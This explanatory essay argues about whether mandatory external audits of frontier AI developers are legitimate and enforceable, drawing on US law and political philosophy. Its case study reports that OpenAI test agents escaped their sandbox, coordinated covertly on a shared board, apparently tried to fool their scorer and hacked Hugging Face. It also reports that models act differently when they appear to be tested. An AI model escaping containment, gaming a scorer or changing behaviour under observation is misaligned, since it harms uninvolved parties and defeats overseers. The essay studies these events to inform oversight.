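# Legitimacy and enforceability of mandatory external audits of frontier AI developers

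## What a mandatory external audit is

An external audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) company is a structured review by people the company does not employ. They compare what the company does with a stated standard and report their findings in writing. The audit is mandatory when the law requires it. Current proposals apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, these proposals deal mainly with the risk that such a model will contribute to a disaster.

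In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to enact a recurring duty of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), and as of December it is still the only one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to commission yearly audits starting in January 2028. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is pending, and one of its two authors is rewriting it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

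### The companies and their safety plans

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Legislators want a test that a company can apply to itself in advance, so they use computing power and money. The Illinois act covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), and it requires an audit if the developer of such a model has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The federal bill also counts what a developer spends on AI.

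Few firms meet such tests. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their leaders all signed an accord on AI regulation with President Trump in September 2026, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Congressman Scott Franklin said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that the federal bill would reach only a "handful of companies". A business that only builds a product on another firm's model is not a frontier developer.

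Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a written plan for finding and reducing severe risks from their models. A framework typically names dangerous abilities a model might have, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and describes what the company will do if a model has them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies had published a framework as of May 2025. US laws call the document a "frontier AI framework" and tie it to catastrophic risk. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The federal bill uses the same two figures. Harms that build up slowly across many users, such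 as emotional dependence on a chatbot, fall outside the definition.

### Why outsiders cannot check the claims unaided

A safety framework is a set of promises about what happens inside a company. A customer can question a model but cannot see whether the company ran the tests it promised, who read the results, or how well it guards the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to copy it. Some models run only inside the company, so customers never use them. Homewood and colleagues point out that the people who carry out a framework know far more about it than everyone else, including the board of directors and most of the staff.

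Publishing more would close only part of the gap. A full account of how a company stops its model from helping with a pathogen would also help people get past the safeguards, and much of the remaining material is hard to interpret without expertise. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Developers who gave more access did so under private contracts and could strongly influence the timing, scope and outcome of the work. (The lead author works at an institute that campaigns for compulsory audits, but the observation about access does not depend on that view.) Governments are also at a disadvantage, because the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's frontier AI law, notes that this is why the state lets companies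 design their own precautions and then needs a way to verify what they report.

A company's own assurances are weak evidence, since a safety team that must approve a launch works for the people who want it. Testing a model from outside also has limits. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on the user's apparent identity. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes the experiment, in which the team changed the identity it presented to the model but kept the tasks the same. The models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but they make outside tests harder to rely on because newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognized the tester.

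### Four things that resemble an external audit

An internal audit is the practice most similar to a mandatory external audit. Employees from one part of a company examine the work of another part and report to management or the board. They can see almost everything and add little risk of a leak. But their employer decides what happens to the report, so a regulator or customer has reason to discount a favourable one.

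An outside evaluator tests a model, for example to measure whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its users. An auditor of the developer checks whether the results reached the people who decided on release, and whether those people kept to the limits they had set. A model can do well on every test while its developer leaves the weights poorly protected. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or an organization and "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true, and an audit in their sense involves both.

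Government inspections are carried out by public officials with public powers, and their findings may go straight into a prosecution. A private auditor works under a contract and sees what the contract, or a law behind it, allows. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed, so officials can clearly do some of this work. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless favour private auditors, because they think governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists and that no single institution should oversee AI alone. In their scheme, the state still sets the minimum requirements for auditors and punishes negligent ones.

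A licence is permission that a company must have before it acts. American drug makers have needed approval before sale since a poisonous medicine, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937. Under an audit requirement alone, a developer may go on selling even after a damning report, unless some rule attaches a consequence to the report. Several proposals involve independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to review AI developers or models. A licence of this kind allows the organization to conduct reviews, but doesn't give any model permission to go on sale.

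### Compliance and adequacy

The term "audit" covers two different kinds of review. A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what its safety framework or the law requires, while an adequacy assessment evaluates whether the developer's measures are good enough.

Suppose a company's safety framework requires only one test. Before each release, an employee asks the new model twenty questions about making a dangerous virus, and the company releases the model only if it refuses more than half of them. If the company always follows this rule and keeps careful records, it will pass a compliance audit but fail an adequacy assessment, because a model that answers nine of the twenty questions is not safe to release, and because one short test reveals almost nothing about the other ways a model could do harm.

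Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction, but they call voluntary compliance checks "reviews" and reserve "audit" for legal obligations. Compliance is the easier of the two to judge because the framework itself supplies the standard. But frameworks are often loose enough that an auditor must first decide what they require. The auditor can take the text as it stands or, more demandingly, break it into a list of specific controls and check that each is in place.

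A compliance audit gives developers a reason to promise less, because a modest plan is easier to comply with. An adequacy assessment removes that incentive, but someone then has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Under the federal bill, reviewers would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Competent people will disagree about that far more often than about whether a test took place, so a developer will have more grounds to contest an unfavourable finding.

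### Legitimacy and enforceability

A government's right to demand an audit is separate from its ability to get one. Legitimacy here means that a body has the right to make a demand and makes it by a fair procedure. Enforceability means that someone can detect refusal or evasion and penalize it heavily enough to secure compliance.

An audit demand can be legitimate but unenforceable, or the reverse. A legislature might debate an audit duty in public, give companies time to prepare and let them contest any penalty in court, but set the penalty at a sum that a large developer earns in a few minutes. Hardly anyone would question its right to require the audit, but a developer with something to hide would pay and carry on. By contrast, an official who can cancel a company's government contracts with a telephone call might demand its internal test results by Friday, citing no rule and offering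 no hearing. The company would very likely comply, even though the demand is arbitrary and the company does not know whether its rivals face the same one or what would satisfy it.

Actual laws are usually a mixture. In Illinois, only the state's Attorney General can seek a fine over a missing audit, and must do so through a civil action, so the developer can defend itself before a judge. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. That is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just large enough to be covered, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

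A heavy fine would not be enough either, because no one can punish an evasion until someone discovers it. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that an audit thorough enough to rule out serious deception by the developer was not yet feasible. Until it is, enforcement will work better against a company that openly refuses an auditor than against one that admits the auditor but withholds a file.

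### Five questions to ask of any audit scheme

How legitimate and enforceable an audit scheme is depends on its details. Five questions cover most of them: who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, what standard applies, what happens after a bad finding, and who authorized the audit requirement. The same questions apply to audits of company accounts and factory emissions.

It matters who chooses and pays the auditor, because an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that lawmakers in Utah are considering how to prevent this conflict of interest if they make audits compulsory. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard are the standard warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients, and a specialist AI auditor could hardly avoid such dependence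 because there are so few frontier developers. Friendship with a developer's staff can also make an auditor lenient. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies alongside the staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

An auditor's access depends partly on how many documents the developer provides, but more documents do not always help. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none, and that auditors chiefly need to talk to people. Developers reasonably worry that auditors could misuse their access. Homewood and colleagues cite an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a flaw during a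 security review and later used it to reach customer data at Capital One, a bank. Reading rooms on the company's premises and a log of every file the auditor opens reduce that risk, but make the auditor's work less convenient.

There is no agreed standard yet for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. At the panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure, and suggested borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The suggestion suits an industry that is not eager to be audited, but it is correct, because without a standard two auditors can examine the same company and reach opposite but defensible findings.

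A bad finding may have no consequences, or it may lead to publication, a fine or a halt. When the audit is voluntary, the company that commissioned it decides how to respond. Homewood and colleagues list three options: the company can carry on as planned, delay certain steps until it has fixed the most important failings, or delay them until it complies in every area.

The demand for an audit may come from the developer itself, a legislature, an agency acting under a statute, or an official acting alone. The September accord between the companies and President Trump provides for external auditors, but AP describes it as voluntary. A company that volunteers can withdraw when the findings become uncomfortable, while a company audited under a statute cannot. The auditor, the files and the report might be the same in both cases, but only the company under the statute has a claim to be told what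 entitles the state to compel it.

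## What could justify compelling a company to be audited

Few people object when the state inspects restaurant kitchens, but most would object if it inspected every home once a year to check that the householder was obeying the law. Anyone who wants to compel AI companies to admit auditors has to explain why a company is more like the kitchen than the home. There are five common explanations: the company puts outsiders at risk, it chose its trade, it enjoys legal privileges, it alone holds information that others need, and it has power over other people. Several of these also apply to individual citizens. An attack that OpenAI's models carried out in July 2026 is a good case for testing these explanations.

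### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole intrusion to autonomous AI agents, which are models that software allows to act on their own, for example by running commands. The company had found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement and did not know whose model was responsible.

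According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had been measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the test, called ExploitGym, in sealed-off computing environments and switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. On July 8 agents began to exploit a flaw in the service that supplied these environments with software, and through it they reached the internet. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, then combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of its production workers, the processes that handle datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

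Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI let in three outside researchers, two from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, shared an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool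 it. On either account, Hugging Face was an uninvolved company that happened to store related material.

OpenAI had warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the software service as a route into the network, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5 staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. Staff made repairs, and the cyber tests resumed on July 7. The leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know what the agents' messages to each other meant. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. It connected the break-in with its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next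 day.

The harm was small by the standard of the American audit laws. Nobody died, and none of these accounts describes damage close to $1 billion. It is also unclear whether an audit would have prevented the attack, since a yearly visit could easily have missed the six weeks between the May sighting and the break-in. But an auditor could have checked beforehand whether OpenAI had a rule for stopping a dangerous test, and whether alerts reached someone with the authority to apply it.

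### Risk to people who never agreed to it

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. Hugging Face was clearly one of those others, since it had no say in whether OpenAI tested hacking abilities with the safeguards off. Neither did the users whose private data it held. The agents also broke into an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. The flaws in Hugging Face's software and some users' carelessness with their credentials did not amount to consent to being hacked.

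The same argument applies to individuals. Drivers endanger pedestrians, so governments require them to hold a licence and insurance, and many also require regular inspections of the car. Someone who stores explosives in a garage can expect an inspection too. A frontier developer therefore differs from most citizens in the size of the risk it creates and the number of strangers exposed to it, more than in being a company. Most of what people do at home could not injure a thousand strangers, so the argument gives little reason to inspect it. Inspections can also be limited to what affects safety, as when an inspector checks a car's brakes without reading the driver's letters.

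Every activity imposes some risk on others, even riding a train with a cold, so risk can justify a mandatory audit only above some threshold. Computing power and revenue are rough proxies for danger. The threshold should not depend on a product launch, because the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack was one that OpenAI never intended to release.

An alternative to audits, even for someone who accepts all this, is to let companies act freely and sue them for any harm they cause. This works when the victim can identify who caused the harm and the culprit can afford to pay for it. Hugging Face could not identify the culprit from its own evidence, and nobody could pay for the worst disasters that the audit laws are meant to address.

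### Choosing a regulated trade

People who open a restaurant know that inspectors will come, and in that sense they accept inspection. A frontier developer might be said to accept audits in the same way. John Locke argued similarly in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that even someone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that staying aboard a ship doesn't show that a man accepts the captain's rule if he was carried on asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea.

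Hume's reply holds for citizens, who did not choose where to be born and often cannot leave, but not for a company. Its founders chose to start it, its managers chose to train frontier models, and they can stop, though it would cost them money. But this distinction depends on whether the rules govern a trade or a person's whole life, so a self-employed doctor is in the same position as a company.

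Consent of this kind cannot justify the conditions themselves. If entering a trade meant accepting whatever conditions the state attached to it, the state could require software engineers to open their homes to the police. Someone has to show separately that a condition is reasonable. Today's frontier developers also entered the business before any state required them to be audited, so entering it did not mean accepting audits. Some of them have publicly supported audits, but their consent does not bind their rivals. The argument does support giving developers fair warning. A developer that keeps training frontier models after a legislature has announced an audit duty, and has had time to prepare or withdraw, has less cause to complain than one that learns of the duty only when the audit begins.

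### Privileges granted by law

Shareholders in a company with limited liability usually can't lose more than they paid for their shares. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and insurance, and its model causes $100 billion of damage. The company goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other $80 billion. Since the law gives investors this protection, the argument goes, the government may require the company to be audited in return.

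How much the state may ask of a company depends partly on what a corporation is. The concession theory holds that a corporation exists only because the state grants it a charter, so the state may set the terms. The contractual theory treats a corporation as a convenient name for agreements among people. The best-known version is Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 account of the firm as a nexus of contracts. On this view, the state registers something that private people have made, and those people keep their rights when they act through it. A third view, developed by the German jurist Otto von Gierke, treats an organization as a real entity with a will of its own, which can bear blame that belongs to no single member and perhaps hold rights too.

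Taken alone, the concession theory would allow too much. A state could make support for the ruling party a condition of the charter. The law also grants citizens privileges such as marriage and copyright, but this does not entitle officials to inspect their marriages every year. The contractual theory has the opposite weakness, because it covers only those who agree to limit their claims. A company's lenders can do so, but Hugging Face signed no agreement about damage from OpenAI's tests. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman made this point in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) and proposed that shareholders pay their share of the harm a company does to strangers.

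The privilege that matters here is therefore the cap on what investors owe to strangers the company harms. It supports checks on dangers that could cause such losses, but gives no reason to audit a developer's hiring or advertising. Even in this respect, companies differ from citizens only in degree, because an individual who causes a disaster can also go bankrupt. And very rich partners who trained a frontier model with unlimited liability would put their neighbours in just as much danger, so limited liability strengthens the case for audits but cannot be its foundation.

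### Information that only the company holds

Hugging Face had good records of what happened on its own machines. Its timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. But the records could not show why the agents had attacked or whether others would follow. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, 2026). On July 24, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). It published the report on August 26, five weeks after admitting its part in the attack.

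The outside investigation depended on OpenAI too. OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. Their scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident and the earlier incidents in training. METR found the company very forthcoming and said that, apart from redactions marked in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It also disclosed that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. Any investigator who needs an invitation faces the same pressure. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for deeper access that would let investigators search training data for earlier incidents of the same kind.

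A citizen also knows things that nobody else knows, such as most of their own thoughts and plans. If exclusive knowledge were enough to justify inspection, nobody would have any privacy. The information argument therefore justifies audits only together with the argument from risk. Outsiders are entitled to the information because their safety depends on it.

Secrecy also protects different things for a person and a company. People need privacy to think, make mistakes and be close to someone. A stranger who reads a person's diary does harm even if he tells nobody. A company has no inner life to protect. Its trade secrets and security measures are valuable because rivals and thieves do not know them, so an auditor who reads them and keeps them confidential does little harm. Confidentiality rules can therefore meet most of a company's objection to inspection, but very little of a citizen's.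 These rules do not justify unlimited access, since an auditor has no reason to demand what outsiders can learn from published documents or by testing the model.

### Power over others

A company can have power over people it never injures. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines domination as being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master can stop being kind whenever he likes.

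Hugging Face experienced a mild form of such dependence during the attack. Its staff first tried to analyse the intruder's commands with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff had to run GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines instead. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safety measures, but rules it had no part in making had still limited how it could defend itself.

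Ordinary citizens have little power of this kind. People who do have it, such as judges, police officers and the guardians of children, have to accept supervision in that role but keep their privacy outside it. Supervision again depends on the role, whatever the legal form. The argument is safest when confined to the power to injure people or to make decisions they cannot escape. Newspapers have power over politicians and readers, but a state that audited them for that reason would be a censor. The argument also applies to the state, because an official who could enter any developer's offices at will would dominate the developer.

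### What gives a demand authority

Good reasons for an audit do not establish who has the authority to order one. If a rival company demanded an audit of OpenAI and gave every argument above, OpenAI would still have no obligation to comply.

The philosopher Joseph Raz's influential answer, the service conception of authority, holds that an authority is legitimate when it serves the people it directs. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its two main conditions. The normal justification thesis requires that people act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by relying on their own judgement. The independence condition requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself. Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. Members want the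 marina to run well, the board can better judge how to achieve that, and few people regard the toys as a question of personal freedom. The board's rule therefore replaces the members' own weighing of the matter, rather than being one more consideration for them to weigh. Raz did not think these two conditions were always sufficient.

A developer already has reason not to injure strangers, and compelling it to accept an auditor could be justified if it is then likely to act on that reason better. In June 2026 OpenAI's staff judged that a run could continue, although another team had seen related behaviour a month earlier. An outsider assigned to check whether warnings had reached the right people might have served OpenAI's own purposes. Competition strengthens the case for compulsion, since a developer that slows down alone to check its work may lose customers to one that does not.

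AI companies' best reply also comes from Raz's theory. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he allowed that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, because the expert knows more. AI companies could claim the same exemption. But expertise does not make a pharmacologist a reliable judge of a drug she is selling. The companies' claim is plausible when an official dictates how to train a model, but much weaker when they are required to let someone else check whether they did what they promised.

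The independence condition applies differently to citizens and companies. People should choose their own beliefs, friends and spouses even if an official would choose better. A company makes few such decisions, although its employees make many.

Placani objects that people often cannot know whether an authority meets these conditions. They may only be able to act as if it does, and they may have no common scale for comparing better decisions with the freedom to decide. This is a serious problem for AI audits, because nobody has yet shown that auditors judge catastrophic risk better than developers do. It is less serious when the auditor is checking a fact, such as whether a test took place.

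Others think Raz left out something more basic. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Scott Hershovitz argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the service conception cannot convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from. If five engineers who judge AI risk better than any legislature started issuing orders to OpenAI, they might pass Raz's test even though nobody appointed them. Raz discussed this kind of criticism in *The Problem of Authority*, where he took up the claim that rulers need a special bond with the people they rule and considered whether consent or membership of a community could supply it.

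Democratic approval matters for audits because how much risk people should tolerate is only partly a technical question. Those who bear the risk should have a say, and a legislature gives them an imperfect one. Illinois voters can remove the legislators who wrote their state's audit law, but people in other states and countries who face risks from the same models cannot.

A majority can still treat a company unfairly, so procedure matters too. The developer should know the rule in advance, and the same rule should bind comparable rivals. If an audit finds against the developer, the developer should receive reasons and a chance to answer them. If it thinks a demand goes too far, a neutral person should be able to review the demand before anyone punishes the developer for refusing. Lawyers call this pre-compliance review, and American courts have made it part of constitutional law.

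### Objections to compulsory audits

The people who make up a company keep their rights when they take a job or buy a share. This gives the company only a limited objection to an audit, because the objection depends on what the audit does to those people. An auditor who reads the memo approving a model's release learns little about anyone's private life, and shareholders have a weak claim to keep the memo secret, since most of them could not obtain it themselves. An auditor who reads an engineer's messages about her divorce does invade her privacy, even if the messages are on a company server.

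Unlike a search for evidence of a crime, a yearly audit of every developer above a threshold singles nobody out. It therefore doesn't treat everyone as a suspect, as some critics of inspection without suspicion object, any more than airport screening accuses the passengers. Waiting for suspicion would also fail in the cases that matter most. Outsiders, for example, had no particular reason to suspect OpenAI before it came forward. But auditing every developer isn't enough to justify the intrusion, or the yearly search of every home would be acceptable too. The intrusion also has to be small in relation to the danger, and prosecutors should not be able to use the audit to look for unrelated offences.

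The objection about the regulator is harder to answer. An incompetent regulator may approve a dangerous developer, leaving the public worse off than with no audit at all. A regulator captured by the industry may write a standard that its favourite company already meets but a new competitor cannot. A political one may use audits to punish opponents. On Raz's view, an incompetent regulator lacks authority over the matters it does not understand. To prevent capture, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that public interest groups get the same information as the regulator and the power to sue, so that the regulator and the company cannot settle things between themselves. Sharing secrets about dangerous models that widely would be unwise, but a few outsiders with security clearance could do the same job. To guard against political abuse, a legislature can have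 an auditor report the facts, a separate official seek any penalty, and a judge impose it.

None of these arrangements can fully prevent determined abuse. But without an audit, the company decides whether its own precautions were adequate, and it is a biased judge too. The objection is most convincing against a law that lets an official choose whom to audit and for what, and least against a fixed duty that a court can interpret.

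### Three borderline cases

A lone researcher who studies small models at home should be exempt. Her work endangers few people, and an inspection would expose her private life. But if she takes a powerful model with public weights, strips out its safeguards and offers it to anyone who asks, the argument from risk applies to her as it would to a company. The state should still examine the model and the rented computers it runs on before asking to enter her home, because that is less intrusive.

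A small start-up, like OpenAI, has limited liability and chose its line of business. If it builds a scheduling tool on someone else's model, the risk is too small to justify the cost of a yearly audit. But a company with 40 employees, $2 billion from investors and no product could train a frontier model. The Illinois audit duty would not apply to it because it has no revenue, although it would put people in no less danger than OpenAI does. Spending on AI is a better guide to risk than revenue, and an audit duty triggered by high spending or high revenue would cover this company.

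An employee's private messages are the hardest case, because they may contain what an auditor needs. Suppose an engineer writes to a friend, on her own phone, that her team skipped a safety test. The arguments for auditing her employer do not apply to her, because she has no limited liability and does not set company policy. The auditor may ask to interview her, and the law may protect her if she chooses to speak. Access to her phone should require individual suspicion and a warrant. Messages about the test on a company channel do not need the same protection, provided staff know auditors may read them. If work and private messages share a channel, someone other than the auditor can remove the private ones first.

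### When an audit of a very large company would be illegitimate

A larger developer can impose more risk, but its size does not give officials a general right to enter. Forcing even the largest developer to undergo an audit would be illegitimate if no law authorized it. The company could still agree to an audit voluntarily, but an official who threatened to punish a refusal would be abusing his position.

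An audit order would also be illegitimate if its real purpose had nothing to do with the danger. An agency might order an audit because the company's chief executive criticized the president, or because the agency wanted the company's methods for its own use. Auditing one developer but not its equally dangerous rivals is evidence of such a motive, unless the agency can point to a relevant difference, such as a recent incident.

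The company could fairly object if it could not have known the standard, if no developer could meet it, if it had to pay a penalty before any neutral person had heard its case, or if the auditor worked for a competitor. A legislature that wants to ban frontier training should say so and defend the ban in public, rather than set a standard that no developer can meet.

Finally, an audit can be too broad or too dangerous for its purpose. Demanding every message a company's employees sent last year would violate the privacy of thousands of people to answer questions that a few interviews and release records could settle. If an auditor insisted on copying a model's weights to a less secure computer, the audit would put outsiders at risk by making the model easier to steal. The company would be right to refuse until the auditor agreed to work on the company's premises.

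## Court rulings on inspecting companies and citizens

The US Constitution gives a developer several ways to resist an audit in court. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. The Fifth lets people refuse to incriminate themselves and requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The First limits the government's power to make anyone speak. Judges worked out how these rules apply to companies in cases about a warehouse, a junkyard and motels, so a court hearing a challenge to an AI audit will have to reason by analogy.

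### A home and a warehouse

On June 5, 1967, the U.S. Supreme Court decided two cases about people who had refused inspections. *Camara v. Municipal Court* concerned a man who leased the ground floor of a San Francisco apartment building and lived in the back of it. The building's manager told a city inspector about this during a routine yearly visit, and the inspector asked to look around because he believed the building's permit did not allow anyone to live on the ground floor. The tenant turned inspectors away three times because they had no warrant, and the city prosecuted him. *See v. City of Seattle* concerned a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse during a citywide check. A court had convicted him and given him a suspended $100 fine.

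The Court ruled for both men. It reasoned that an occupant who meets an inspector at the door cannot tell whether the law requires the visit, how far the inspector may look or whether anyone authorized him. The occupant can find out only by refusing and risking a conviction, whereas a warrant settles these points beforehand. But the Court rejected the tenant's claim that inspectors needed evidence against his home in particular. Faulty wiring can't be seen from the street, so a magistrate may issue a warrant because enough time has passed since the last inspection, or because of the type of building. A yearly audit of every developer above a threshold fits this reasoning well. It would require a reasonable rule for choosing whom to audit, but not suspicion of any particular developer.

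The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes, though less strongly. In *See*, the Court said that officials may reasonably inspect businesses in many more situations than homes. It also did not question licensing schemes that require an inspection before a product goes on sale.

Justice Tom Clark dissented in both cases, partly because he expected many more people to refuse inspections. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, about one household in six refused in 1966 (2,540 out of 16,171). San Francisco, where the law required people to admit inspectors, had fewer than ten refusals in a year. The gap is large enough to suggest that a legal duty reduces refusals, though the two cities may have differed in other ways.

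### Demands for documents

An AI auditor needs records and interviews more than a physical inspection, and the government has long had wide power to demand records from companies. The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) arose after the Federal Trade Commission ordered several salt producers to stop certain trade practices. The companies filed reports to show that they had obeyed, and the Commission accepted them. It later demanded new reports to check that they were still obeying, a method it had not used before, and the companies refused.

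The Court sided with the Commission. It held that an agency may check whether a company is obeying the law without first accusing it of anything. The agency's demand is valid if it falls within the agency's legal authority, is not too indefinite, and covers reasonably relevant information. The Court also expected companies to ask the agency for better terms before going to a judge, which these companies had not done. Under this standard, an agency could easily demand the results of the tests that a developer commits to in its safety framework, but a demand for all of the developer's files would probably fail.

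Lawyers sometimes cite *Morton Salt* for the broader claim that companies have no constitutional right to privacy. Pollman points out in *A Corporate Right to Privacy* that the Supreme Court has never directly decided whether they have one. A developer can still argue that a particular demand is unreasonable, but it is unlikely to persuade a judge that its records are as private as a person's diary.

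### Closely regulated industries

In some trades, officials may inspect without a warrant. The federal government tried to extend this exception to nearly every employer after a dispute in Pocatello, Idaho. In September 1975, a workplace-safety inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business. The agency had chosen the business through its selection process, without having received a complaint. The manager, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant, and the inspector did not have one.

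In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three that federal workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to inspect a business without its consent. The government had argued that all businesses in interstate commerce were used to federal supervision of working conditions. The Court replied that the exception to the warrant requirement covers only unusual trades, such as selling liquor or guns, and not businesses in general. Governments have supervised these trades so closely and for so long that anyone who enters them expects supervision and "in effect consents" to it.

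The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) sets out the exception in most detail. In November 1982 five plain-clothes police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn, where he took cars apart and sold the pieces. Burger had neither the licence nor the record of vehicles that state law required. The officers copied identification numbers from cars and parts, checked them against a police computer and found that some were stolen. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search and listed three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

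- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade. New York had one because car theft was rising and junkyards were the main market for stolen parts.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work. Stolen parts pass quickly through a junkyard, so inspectors need surprise.
- The law must do the job of a warrant. It has to tell the owner that inspections will happen and what they cover, and it has to limit the inspectors' choice of time, place and scope.

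New York did not regulate car dismantlers specifically until 1973. The Court gave this little weight because cars were fairly new and dismantling them was a branch of the junk trade, which New York City had regulated for at least 140 years. A state constitution may protect businesses more than the federal one does. New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), so a state audit law has to satisfy both constitutions.

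### Does AI development qualify?

Los Angeles required hotels to record details about their guests, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015).

The city had argued that hotels were closely regulated. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered that in 45 years the Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Hotels needed licences and had to meet hygiene standards, she wrote, but so did many other businesses, and nothing inherent in running a hotel posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Little's *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* reads the decision as restricting the earlier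 doctrine. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in his dissent that the exception depends on what owners expect, not on how dangerous their trade is. He noted that lower courts had applied it to many other businesses, including pharmacies, nursing homes and rabbit dealers.

A government that wanted to inspect AI developers without warrants could make a decent argument that their work is dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of OpenAI's normal work, whereas a hotel becomes dangerous only when a guest misuses it. The argument from history is much weaker. Even the Illinois audits have not started, a company needs no licence to train a frontier model, and AI development is not a branch of an older, heavily supervised trade, as car dismantling was. Dense federal rules could bring AI developers within the exception even if the rules were new, because the age of a regulation is only one factor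 under *Burger*. For now, a legislature that relied on the exception would be taking a large and unnecessary risk.

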